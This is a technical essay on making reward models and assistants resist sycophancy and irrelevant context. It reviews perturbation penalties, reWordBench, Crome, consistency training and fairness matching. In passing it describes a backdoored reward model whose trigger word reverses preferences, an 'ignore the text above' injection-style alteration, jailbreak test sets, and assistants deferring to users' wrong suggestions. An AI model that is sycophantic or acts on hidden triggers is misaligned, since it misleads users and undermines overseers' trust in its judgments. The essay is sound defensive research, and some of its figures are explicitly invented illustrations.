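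Take the question "Should I leave my job to freelance?" from a user who has four months of savings and one client. The balanced response gives the case for and against quitting and mentions the savings. The one-sided response gives only the case for quitting. Both have the same length and the same warm opening, so that style doesn't decide the result. The reward model scores both responses under three goals:

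- Neutral: "I want to make up my mind about this."
- Leaning toward quitting: "I want to feel confident about quitting."
- Leaning toward staying: "I want to feel at ease about staying."

The neutral goal controls for the effect of stating any goal at all. The table shows invented margins for three kinds of reward model. A positive margin means the balanced response scores higher. The last row adds a request for which the one-sided response should score higher.

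| What the user writes | Follows the lean | Ignores goals | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goal | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Confident about quitting | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| At ease about staying | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| "Write the case for quitting, for a debate" | −1.0 | +0.6 | −1.0 |

The reward model is faulty if the margin falls when the user leans toward quitting and rises when the user leans toward staying. In the first column, the margin differs by 1.8 between these two goals. To allow for ordinary instability, the tester can reword the neutral goal several times and count only changes larger than those the rewording produces. Such a change is a fault even if the balanced response still scores higher, because training can amplify a small bias.

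A reward model that ignores the user's goals passes the first three rows and fails only the debate row, so without that row it would get a perfect score.

### The debater and the decider

The debater and the person deciding whether to quit both point toward the same side, but they will use the answer differently. The debater asked for one side, and an opponent will supply the other. The other person asked an open question and also mentioned a preference. Nobody else in that conversation will bring up the savings, and the person has to live with the result.

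*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) grades advice from 0 to 3 on whether it advances the goal the user stated, rather than a related, reframed or "more comfortable" one. On this scale, a survey of both sides would score low as advice to the debater, who would have to pick out the useful half and might still lack arguments.

The same scale, however, gives the wrong result when applied literally to the decider. A pep talk fully serves the goal "I want to feel confident about quitting", and the balanced answer might lose marks for undermining it. The goal is better read as wanting confidence that will last through the first slow month. An answer can serve that goal by stating what would justify confidence, perhaps a second client and a few more months of savings, and by admitting that the user doesn't have them yet.

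The meaning of a coverage score also depends on the request. An answer with half the usual number of points has a relative coverage rate of 0.5, but it may be exactly right for the debater and a serious failure for the decider. Useful-item recall works better, provided the list of useful items changes with the request. The debater needs arguments for quitting and replies to the likely objections. The decider needs the points that could change the decision, such as savings, clients, health insurance and the chance of returning to a salaried job.

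A reward model with one fixed weight for one-sidedness would score answers wrongly for one of the two users. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that grades an answer on a list of behaviours and learns a weight for each. The researchers fitted it to preferences that Gemma, an open language model, gave under the guidance of Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic publishes for its assistant. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the model learned a positive weight for it. They then fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive a positive weight, but let the weights on the two items about political arguments be positive or negative. This seems sensible, since arguing one side of a political question is a fault in some conversations and what the user asked for in others.

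The hard cases lie between the two users. Suppose the decider writes, "Give me the reasons to quit." This is a request for one side, but from someone who may act on it. An answer can give the reasons and add one sentence about the savings. Unrequested warnings may be paternalistic, and this user may have spent months hearing the case against quitting from a partner, but that is mainly a reason to avoid a long lecture. A user who already knows about the savings can read one sentence in a few seconds.

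The missing sentence matters more when the stakes are higher. A user who leans toward one of two films for the evening doesn't need to hear the case for the other. *From Preference Data to Personalization* labels each user claim by its validity and its stakes, and a label for stakes would help here too.

The best answer also depends on timing. A user who handed in her notice yesterday and wants to feel confident about it has already decided, so arguments for staying are of little use to her. A good answer would still help her plan around the four months of savings.

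## Training reward models on perturbed context

A developer who finds that a reward model's margins follow the user's hopes can try to train the fault away. The common recipe takes an input, alters it in a way that shouldn't change the verdict, and penalises any difference between the two results:

loss = preference loss + α × (output for the original − output for the altered copy)².

The standard preference loss fits the model to human choices, and α sets the weight on consistency. "Output" can mean the score of a single answer or the margin between two answers, and the choice matters a good deal when the perturbation is a remark about the user.

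### A penalty on scores or on margins

Of the two remarks added to the ibuprofen question, only the leading one reversed the ranking. The score shifts of the plain and soothing answers are s₁ and s₂, respectively.

| Added remark | s₁ and s₂ | Score penalty, s₁² + s₂² | Margin penalty, (s₁ − s₂)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I like jazz." | −1.1 and −1.1 | 2.42 | 0 |
| "I'm sure it's harmless." | −0.6 and +0.4 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

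The score penalty charges almost five times as much for the jazz remark, which changed no verdict, as for the remark that did. The margin penalty charges only for the second. A little algebra connects them:

s₁² + s₂² = ½(s₁ − s₂)² + ½(s₁ + s₂)².

The score penalty is therefore half the margin penalty plus a term that penalizes any shift the two answers share. For the jazz remark, all of the 2.42 comes from the shared shift.

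When training compares answers to the same prompt, a score shift shared by all of them is mostly harmless, so the margin penalty fits better. The score penalty makes sense if a developer compares scores across users, and it needs only one answer per request. But it also prevents the model from lowering the scores of all available answers when none of them suits the user. If the score penalty were applied to every change of profile, it would enforce the state-invariance principle of Harry and colleagues and prevent the reward model from personalising anything.

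Training can also reduce either penalty by shrinking all the scores. Halving them changes the margin from +0.8 to +0.4 before the leading remark and from −0.2 to −0.1 after it, so the margin penalty falls from 1.00 to 0.25. The preference loss on the original pair rises from 0.37 to 0.51. With α = 1, the total drops from 1.37 to 0.76, but the soothing answer still scores higher after the remark. Because the loss can fall without fixing the model, the developer also has to check the flip rate.

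### Twenty-eight alterations and one penalty

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, started from RewardBench, a standard test on which the best reward models pick the better of two answers at least 95% of the time. They altered its questions and answers in 28 ways that should leave the ranking alone. The alterations fall into three groups:

- Fixed templates, such as ten quotation marks on each side of the text, a made-up Twitter handle, or "and true is true" repeated five times.
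- Natural noise, such as paraphrases, typos, a missing word, or a round trip through Spanish or through speech.
- Changes for one domain, such as renamed variables in code, known jailbreak prompts around a harmful request, or a different layout for a maths answer.

Accuracy fell substantially for large and small models, and for fine-tuned reward models and LLM judges. It dropped below 50% under some of the harsher alterations. Of seven fine-tuned models, the one that ranked first on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

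Some of the original accuracy on RewardBench's maths problems came from the layout of the answers. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts and left the mathematics unchanged, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

Their remedy is a score penalty. They trained on HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations in which each answer has ratings, so the main loss pulls the score towards the rating s. Llama 3 70B paraphrased each answer y into ỹ, and the training minimised

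(R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))², with α = 10.

The fixed ratings also prevent the shrinking trick. Data augmentation, a simpler alternative, treats the paraphrase as another example with the same rating. Suppose an answer is rated 3, and one model scores both versions 3.4 while another scores the original 3.4 and the paraphrase 2.6. With augmentation, both models have a loss of 0.32, because every score is off by 0.4. With the penalty, the loss is 0.16 for the consistent model and 6.56 for the inconsistent one.

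The table compares a standard reward model with the penalised one on the four parts of the test. "Altered" is the average over all the alterations that apply.

| Part of the test | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Penalised, original | Penalised, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
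| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On hard chat, the penalty roughly halved the drop, from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but about half of that improvement comes from a lower starting score. On safety, the penalised model was worse on both versions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of explicit safety examples in HelpSteer2, but the dataset has no explicit code or arithmetic examples either, and the penalty helped on those tasks. The augmented model's drop was between those of the other two models in every case.

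The penalty also reduced the drop on alterations that were not in the training. Excluding paraphrases, the drop shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points on chat and from 21.9 to 16.6 on reasoning. Oddly, the drop on paraphrases hardly moved on hard chat (6.6 to 6.4) and grew slightly on reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). This suggests that the penalty made the model less sensitive to alterations in general more than it taught the model to recognize paraphrases.

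One alteration not used in training comes fairly close to irrelevant context. It copies the better answer into the prompt, says to ignore the text above, and then asks the real question. The standard model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%, far below chance, perhaps because the better answer now looked like a copy of text the user had dismissed. Accuracy on the altered version was 65.8% with α = 10 and 72.0% with α = 20, though the latter lowered accuracy on the original by five points. So the model learned to disregard much of the copied text without seeing such prompts in training. But an explicit instruction to ignore something is an easier cue than a stray line in a profile that isn't marked as irrelevant.

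Wu and colleagues also used the penalised model to choose the best of 64 answers, and fine-tuned an assistant on answers chosen this way. The resulting outputs beat those from the standard model in up to 59% of comparisons, and stricter controls for length gave similar results. Two language models judged the comparisons, and they may share some of the biases that the penalty removes.

### Ties under an unrelated question

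Paraphrasing works only if the rewrite preserves the quality of the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that teaches reward models to ignore style without rewriting it, by adding two kinds of training pair.

For the first kind, a language model lists the attributes that decide quality for a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer so that one attribute gets better or worse and the rest change as little as possible. For example, it might delete the warning about stomach bleeding from the plain ibuprofen answer. The original should score higher, and the reward model can learn fairly precisely why. Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once, so the reason for the preference is unclear.

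The rewrite can't isolate the attribute completely, because the answer without the warning is also shorter. A reward model could learn from this pair that longer answers are better. To counter this, Srivastava and colleagues use the second kind of pair, which places the same two answers under a new question, such as "What is the capital of Mongolia?", and labels them a tie. Neither answer helps the person asking, so the missing warning no longer matters, but the answers still differ in length. If the model still prefers the longer one, training on the tie label corrects it. They do the same with answer pairs from the original data, to cover differences in style that don't come from the rewriting.

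With m for the margin, the full loss is

−Σ log σ(m) over the ordinary and rewritten pairs, plus −(λ/2) Σ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)] over the ties.

The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would drive the scores of tied answers apart, but its explanation matches the version given here. The loss for a tie is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.77 at 0.8 and 1.55 at 3, so it pulls large margins down hardest. Because the loss constrains only the margin, both answers can still score badly under the question about Mongolia, as they should.

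Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. They compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models built on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
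| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome was most accurate with this combination of base model and reward-model type, out of six. Across the six, its average gain on RRM ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points. Accuracy on safety rose in all of them, by 6.5 to 12.4 points, but accuracy on hard chat fell in three. With a weaker rewriter, Gemma 3 27B, the gain in the table's setting was about half as large.

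Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 alterations from reWordBench, which Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt because Wu and colleagues had not released it. But relative to their scores on the original test, Crome lost 19.8% of its accuracy and RRM lost 21.5%, so Crome already had most of its advantage on unaltered inputs. When GPT-4 compared the answers each model picked from 32 candidates, Crome's pick won 45% of the time against the standard model's and lost 22%.

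Labeling two answers as tied under an unrelated question worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, it worked better to rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style, then label the two as tied. Adding any kind of tie tested gave better results than training on the rewritten pairs alone.

Training on the tie label gives a reward model half of what it needs to handle user context. The model learns that the margin between answers should vanish when the question no longer fits them, so a preference has to come from the link between question and answer. DARM likewise pushes the score to depend on what came before the answer. But when a user profile contains an irrelevant line, the margin should stay the same, and Crome's data has no examples in which a fact is added to the question and the verdict doesn't change.

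### Editing the features instead of retraining

A developer may not have access to the original training data, or may not want to retrain. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) keeps the reward model frozen and changes its internal activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features (here 16,384), only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing.

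The researchers collected pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly, and altered them until the ranking flipped. One alteration paraphrased the answers. Another added a short phrase to each, praising the worse answer and warning against the better one. The altered inputs switched on features that were rarely active otherwise. The paper then tries two repairs:

- Feature steering finds the 200 features whose activity rises most under alteration and suppresses them whenever the model scores an answer.
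- Learned correction adds a term to the score, R(x, y) + c(x, y), where c is a weighted sum of all the features. Training the weights rewards a restored ranking on altered pairs and charges for c² on unaltered ones.

The correction is similar to a score penalty, except that it keeps the original scores nearly fixed and changes only the altered ones. The table shows results for two Skywork reward models on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. "Restored" is the share of flipped rankings that the correction fixed. The benchmark is RewardBench 2, where the Llama model scored 87.0% and the Qwen model 83.0% before the correction.

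| Reward model and alteration | Steering, restored | Steering, benchmark | Correction, restored | Correction, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, paraphrase | 29.5% | 81.4% | 20.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 8B, added phrase | 25.2% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 4B, paraphrase | 44.0% | 59.6% | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 4B, added phrase | 60.5% | 57.9% | 95.2% | 82.6% |

Steering lowered the Qwen model's benchmark score by more than 23 points, presumably because the suppressed features also contribute to ordinary judgments. The attempt to remove the direction for agreement with the user failed because of the same problem. The learned correction largely avoided this loss, and never lowered benchmark accuracy by more than 0.8 points across the study's four models and two datasets. But it works well only against alterations with a recognisable signature, such as a stock phrase. A paraphrase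 spreads its effect over many small word choices, and most of the rankings in the table that paraphrasing had flipped stayed flipped after correction.

Only one of the alterations changed the prompt and left both answers unchanged. The researchers tested it on a reward model trained on deliberately poisoned data, in which a meaningless trigger word in the prompt reverses the preference. Steering restored 95.1% of the reversed rankings on HH-RLHF, while the learned correction restored only 21.3%. The trigger has no other use, so suppressing its features loses little. Suppressing the features of a sentence like "I want to feel confident about quitting" would lose more, because it consists of ordinary words and a reward model needs the same features to serve other users.

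### Where the perturbation goes

Two further methods explicitly target sycophancy, and both put the cue in the answer. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some answers in a preference dataset, more often to the preferred one. During training, a small classifier predicts which answer in a pair is sycophantic from the reward model's internal representations, and a penalty pushes the reward model to make this prediction impossible. In the most contaminated data, the phrase appeared in 80% of pairs, and in 70% of those it was in the preferred answer. When the phrase was added to the worse answer at test time, a standard reward model was right 79.7% of the time and the model trained with the penalty 86.2%. Without the phrase, they scored 86.4% and 87.2%.

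*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) plants the same phrase and counts how often an assistant produces it in 50 attempts. These tests show that training can make a reward model ignore a stock opening. They provide little evidence about how a reward model handles a user's false belief, because an answer can endorse the belief without using the phrase, and the phrase is appropriate when the user is right.

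| Method | What training alters | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Wording of the answers | Wording, typos, format, jailbreak prompts |
| Srivastava and colleagues | One quality of an answer, or the whole question | The same alterations, plus standard accuracy |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Answers, or a trigger word in the prompt | The same kinds of alteration |
| Li and colleagues | Length, format or a stock phrase in the answers | The same features, plus trained assistants |

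Kumar and colleagues also put their random identity prefixes in the answers. None of these methods was trained or tested with a user's profile or stated goal. Wu and colleagues report preliminary evidence against altering the input. They found that paraphrasing the prompts as well as the answers worked less well, though they give no figures.

### Building the missing pairs

No paper since the start of 2025 seems to report training a reward model on profiles with inserted distractor lines, or on leading goals. The nearest published data is in *PersonaFeedback* (2025), which trains reward models on 10,000 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o-mini. In every pair, the preferred answer was written with the user's persona and the rejected answer without it. Training on these pairs rewards a model for favouring answers that mention the persona, even when the persona is irrelevant to the question.

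Suitable pairs would be fairly easy to construct by taking a request, two answers and a verdict, and making copies that differ only in the context. The margin in the table is the plain ibuprofen answer's lead over the other answer, and it starts at +0.8.

| Added context | Other answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| "I like jazz." | Clinical | Margin stays at +0.8 |
| "My sister is a nurse." | Clinical | Margin stays at +0.8 |
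| "I want to hear that it's harmless." | Soothing | Margin stays at +0.8 |
| "I want to hear that it's dangerous." | Soothing | Margin stays at +0.8 |
| "I'm a nurse on a surgical ward." | Clinical | Clinical answer wins |

The first four rows use a margin penalty, and the last uses the ordinary preference loss with the preference reversed, as in the data of Pitis and colleagues. Without examples like the last row, the model can most easily reduce its loss by ignoring the context.

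The second row adds a harder distractor because easy ones teach little. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) trained language models on multi-step problems with irrelevant facts mixed in. Training on the hardest distractors gave the most robust models, ahead of training on a mixture of difficulties. Those models solved problems rather than scored answers, but a reward model probably also learns more from the detail about the sister who is a nurse than from the one about jazz. The two leading rows are paired so that the model can't learn to discount only reassurance. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained assistants on data of this type, in which a copy of each question has the user favour a wrong option.

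The penalty should treat the original margin as a fixed target and update the model only through the altered copy. Otherwise, it shifts the original margin too. For example, if the leading remark has pushed the margin from +0.8 to −0.2, a plain squared penalty pulls both values equally towards +0.3.

For long profiles, the developer would insert one to a hundred irrelevant lines at random positions so that the model can't rely on where the relevant line usually appears. The test set should use categories of distractor that don't appear in training, since a model that has only memorised that music is irrelevant would pass a test with more music. The test set also needs several neutral rewordings as a baseline, as in the test of leading goals.

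Deciding which copies keep their verdict takes the most work. If a generator inserts "I have a sensitive stomach" as a distractor, the label is false, because that line makes the warning about bleeding matter more. Annotators would have to see each pair with the new line and confirm that their choice still holds. When the line describes a goal, they would often disagree, because the user deciding whether to quit and the user preparing for a debate may describe what they want in almost the same words.

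## Ignoring a cue or learning when to use it

A reward model trained on altered copies of its context can lower its loss in two ways. It can learn which remarks matter for which requests, or it can learn to give every remark less weight. Only the first is cue selectivity, the ability to use a cue when it is informative and disregard it when it is not. Nobody seems to have tested which of the two a reward model learns. Researchers have run such tests on assistants trained with a method closely related to the penalty for moving a margin away from its value without the added context.

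### The clean answer as the target

Consistency training starts from two versions of a prompt. The clean prompt contains only the question, while the wrapped prompt adds a cue, such as the user's remark that they like answer A. The model's answer to the clean prompt becomes the target for the wrapped one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* compares two ways of enforcing this:

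- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on outputs. The model first answers every clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give those same answers to the wrapped prompts.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) works inside the model. The researchers record the original model's activations on the clean prompt, and training shrinks the squared distance between them and the activations on the wrapped prompt. The loss covers only the text that ends both prompts, such as a question that follows the cue.

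Neither version needs anyone to write or label answers, but the training can't teach the model anything it doesn't already do on clean prompts.

An experiment without any training motivated the second version. The researchers copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as it read the wrapped prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. ACT tries to make the model produce those activations on its own. If the model did so perfectly, it would process the question as if the user had offered no opinion.

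The table shows how often two models resisted a wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, and their accuracy on the same questions without the suggestion. The last row shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B, resists | Gemma 3 27B, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resists | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
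| BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Older model's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

The open model gained about 12 points of resistance and lost no accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran with its reasoning switched off, had less room to improve. BCT raised its resistance by 3.2 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. ACT lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points, and the 0.7-point gain in resistance is within the margin of error. On one jailbreak test set, BCT cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

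The researchers warn that the trained models might ignore too much information. Their sycophancy tests can't detect this because the user's suggestion was always wrong. In the pens example, model Y chose £24 without a suggestion, so consistency training would set £24 as its target even when the user correctly suggested £8.

### Correct suggestions lose their influence too

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also tested correct suggestions. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of them. Besides BCT and ACT, they tried AttCT, which matches the model's attention patterns, and RMCT, which uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested letter about as often with the suggestion as without it.

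The table shows the results for Llama. The first two columns give the drop, in percentage points, in how often a wrong cue overturned a correct answer. The other cue types include a planted earlier answer and misleading worked examples. The last column shows how much less of the cue's effect training removed when the cue came just after the answer options instead of before the question. For example, if training removed 90% of the effect when the cue came before the question and 10% when it came after the options, the entry would be 80.

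| Method | Fall, trained cue | Fall, five other cue types | Repair lost after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 20.4 | 0.05 | 87 |
| ACT | 31.8 | 9.5 | 83 |
| AttCT | 28.0 | 7.3 | 85 |
| RMCT | 51.3 | 23.3 | 23 |

By the usual measure, all four methods worked. Gupta and colleagues also measured the effect on correct suggestions, using counterparts of the cave and help rates. They called a repair selective if the model's response to correct cues fell at most half as much as its response to wrong ones. On Gemma, the response to correct cues fell 1.10 to 1.32 times as much as the response to wrong ones. On Llama, it fell 1.24 to 1.36 times as much for three of the methods and 3.55 times as much for BCT, which barely reduced the effect of wrong cues when the researchers averaged over positions.

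A second comparison held the question fixed and varied the suggestion. On questions that a model answered wrongly without help, the user suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by nearly the same amount, with the difference between the two reductions ranging from −2 to +7 points depending on the method and model.

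This is unsurprising, because a model that ignores the cue achieves the lowest loss under each of the loss functions. In addition, four in five training cues were wrong. Even in the 239 cases where the cue was right, Gemma's own clean answer, which served as the BCT target, differed from it 144 times.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own clean answers, with no cues in the prompts, and achieved two-thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained cue, so part of the improvement didn't depend on training with the cue. The training also left the mechanism behind the errors in place. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, carries the cue to the answer. Resetting those heads to their values without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

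### Moving the cue and changing the targets

The dependence on position matters for reward models because a user profile usually sits in a fixed place in the input. A reward model trained with distractors only in the profile might learn to discount the profile but still follow the same distractors in the user's latest message. Gupta and colleagues found that placing the training cues at four different positions extended BCT's repair to cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the repair for cues that came first.

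They also tried training the model directly to judge when to use a cue. If the model's clean answer was correct, they kept it as the target. If the clean answer was wrong and the cue was right, they used the correct answer as the target. They dropped all other examples. On Gemma, the loss for correct cues was still 1.06 times the loss for wrong ones, and the repair for wrong cues was weaker than BCT's. On Llama, this training didn't clearly reduce the effect of wrong cues.

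These are small models that answered only 45% (Gemma) and 53% (Llama) of the training questions correctly, so they had little knowledge to help them judge a suggestion. They also answered with only a letter and no reasoning, although two of the methods were designed for models that reason first. Gupta and colleagues chose the training settings using a single random seed, kept each method's original configuration, and planned the selectivity comparisons only after seeing some results. The rankings between methods are therefore less reliable than the pattern that all four share. Larger models may show the same pattern, since Gupta and colleagues cite a study in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models agreed less with correct users after similar training.

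Other training methods look more promising. Gupta and colleagues cite *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the cue was right. The trained models kept their performance when the cue was right. Gupta and colleagues also report that preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, can teach a model when to accept persuasion, while in one benchmark supervised training on the same targets did not. Reward models also learn from pairs, which gives some reason to think they could learn this too.

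These effects may differ in size for reward models, but a developer who uses only a margin penalty still gives the model an incentive to ignore the cue. In one respect, a reward model's task is easier than the one Gupta and colleagues set. "I'm a nurse" and "I like jazz" differ in content, so a model can learn from the words which of them matters for a question about ibuprofen. But "I think the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong, so a model can tell the two cases apart only by using what it already knows about the question.

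### How much weight an opinion deserves

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that assistants defer to users because they give an opinion too much weight as evidence. If so, they should defer even more to stronger evidence. The researchers tested four recent assistants on multiple-choice questions and varied who endorsed a wrong answer. The assistants followed an outside source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). They followed a user's false belief about as often when they were told that the user would never see the answer, so a wish for approval doesn't explain much of the deference to users.

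Assistants that resisted users more also resisted reliable sources more. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from users 21% of the time and from sources described as reliable 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the assistant had got wrong, so Opus 5 also rejected many useful corrections. Instructing the same assistant not to be sycophantic also lowered both rates, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87, so Opus 5's resistance may not be fully explained by greater confidence in its answers.

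The researchers then looked for a mechanism shared by sycophancy and accepting corrections from reliable sources, using two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When they set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers, the models deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their reading, factual recall and coding stayed nearly the same. When the researchers selected weights using only reliable-source examples, about a third matched the first set, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. The weights behind the two behaviours therefore overlap only partly, which leaves some room to train the behaviours separately.

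On this account, the right training target is neither full agreement nor zero influence. Suppose a question has K options, and users who suggest an answer are right with probability r, with their mistakes spread evenly over the other options. A user suggests option X with probability r if X is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/(K − 1) if some other option is. By Bayes' rule, the suggestion should raise the log-odds of X against any other option by

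ln[r(K − 1) / (1 − r)].

If a reward model's margins behave like log-odds of being correct, this is the bonus a suggested answer should get. With four options, the bonus is 0 if users guess at random (r = 25%), 0.69 if they are right 40% of the time, and 1.6 if they are right 62% of the time.

The two invented models in the pens example both added a bonus of 1.6. Without it, model X preferred the correct £8 to £24 by 0.9, and model Y preferred £24 to £8 by 0.5. The table shows which answer each would choose with different bonuses.

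| Bonus for the suggested answer | X, user wrongly suggests £24 | Y, user correctly suggests £8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £8 | £24 |
| 0.69 | £8 | £8 |
| 1.6 | £24 | £8 |

The middle bonus gives the right answer both times, although it is the same for right and wrong suggestions. It works because Y had less confidence in its wrong answer than X had in its correct one. A model can therefore be selective by weighing a suggestion against its own confidence, but only if it is usually less confident when it is wrong.

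Gupta and colleagues tried a version of this target. They took the assistant's answer probabilities without the cue, adjusted them by the same rule with r = 0.8, and sampled the training answers from the result. On Gemma, the loss for correct cues was 1.45 times the loss for wrong ones, compared with 1.26 for BCT. The choice of r may be part of the reason, since with four options r = 0.8 gives a bonus of about 2.5, enough to overturn most answers the model holds with moderate confidence.

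Nobody has tried a smaller bonus on a reward model, and choosing one requires an estimate of how often users are right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* gives no general rule for how much weight a user's suggestion should get, because that depends on the stakes and on the role the assistant should play. It does recommend judging an update by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the suggestion turned out to be correct. Training a model to follow exactly the suggestions that an answer key marks as correct doesn't meet that standard, because it requires information the model doesn't have.

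This supports treating hopes and beliefs differently in the proposed ibuprofen training pairs. "I want to hear that it's harmless" is not evidence about the drug, so the margin should stay the same. "I'm sure it's harmless" is weak evidence from most people and should shift the margin slightly at most, but it should shift the margin more if a pharmacist says it.

### Matching scores only where the detail is irrelevant

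Race and gender raise a different problem because they should have no weight for many requests but determine the answer to others. The request pairs Demir and colleagues used to test Skywork-Reward-V2 come from a larger set of 2,582 pairs, each with one of three labels.

| Label | Pairs | Example | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Cooking instructions | Same advice, depth and tone |
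| Dependent | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers | Answer changes with the detail |
| Agnostic | 466 | Advice before a blind date | Either approach is acceptable |

Demir and colleagues changed how the assistant's training used the reward model's scores, rather than trying to remove the model's own sensitivity to race and gender. They wanted the assistant to answer both requests in an invariant pair equally well.

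One simple approach is to score each answer under both requests and average the scores. Averaging doesn't penalise unequal treatment, because an answer with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6 and beats an answer that scores 5 under both. The assistant trained this way added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about the person's race or gender.

Another approach, Reward Expectation Matching, compares the average score of the answers to one request with the average score of the answers to the other, and trains the assistant to close the gap. But the reward model may score everything higher under one of the requests, in which case a gap says nothing about the answers. The improved version, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, therefore scores both sets of answers under the same request, after a fixed program swaps words such as "he" and "she". Let x and x′ be the two requests, y and y′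 the answers to them, and τ the word swap. Training minimises

½(E[R(x, y)] − E[R(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[R(x′, y′)] − E[R(x′, τ(y))])²,

where E is the average over the assistant's answers.

In two invented cases, a man and a woman make the same request for savings advice. In the first, the assistant gives both the same advice, and the reward model scores every response 0.2 higher when the user is a man. In the second, the assistant gives men investment advice and women encouragement.

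| Average score | Same advice | Different advice |
|---|---|---|
| Man's request, answers written for men | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Man's request, answers written for women | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Woman's request, answers written for women | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Woman's request, answers written for men | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The plain version compares the first row with the third. It finds a gap of 0.2 where the advice is identical and no gap where it differs, so it is wrong in both cases. The transformed version compares the first row with the second and the third with the fourth. Its gaps are zero where the advice is the same, and 0.4 and 0.2 where it differs, which gives a loss of ½(0.16) + ½(0.04) = 0.10. The method can still miss a difference between two quite different answers if the reward model happens to score them equally under both requests.

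Demir and colleagues tested these methods on a 4-billion-parameter assistant, first training only on invariant pairs. LLM judges rated the transformed version highest for equal treatment, and the reward model scored its general helpfulness close to that of ordinary reinforcement learning. Bias still grew during training, but more slowly. Before training, the reward model gave almost equal scores to answers written for a group and answers written for the other group. Afterwards, it scored the group's own answers 0.41 to 0.97 points higher, depending on the group, and the gap was larger after ordinary reinforcement learning.

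A comparison method shows why multiple-choice tests are not enough. It trained the assistant to give each next word a similar probability under both requests, much as BCT matches whole answers. The trained assistant did well on multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended advice on saving, it told a white user that race was irrelevant and directed a black user to black-led institutions and support groups. The consistency-training studies of sycophancy used multiple-choice questions, so they could have missed such differences.

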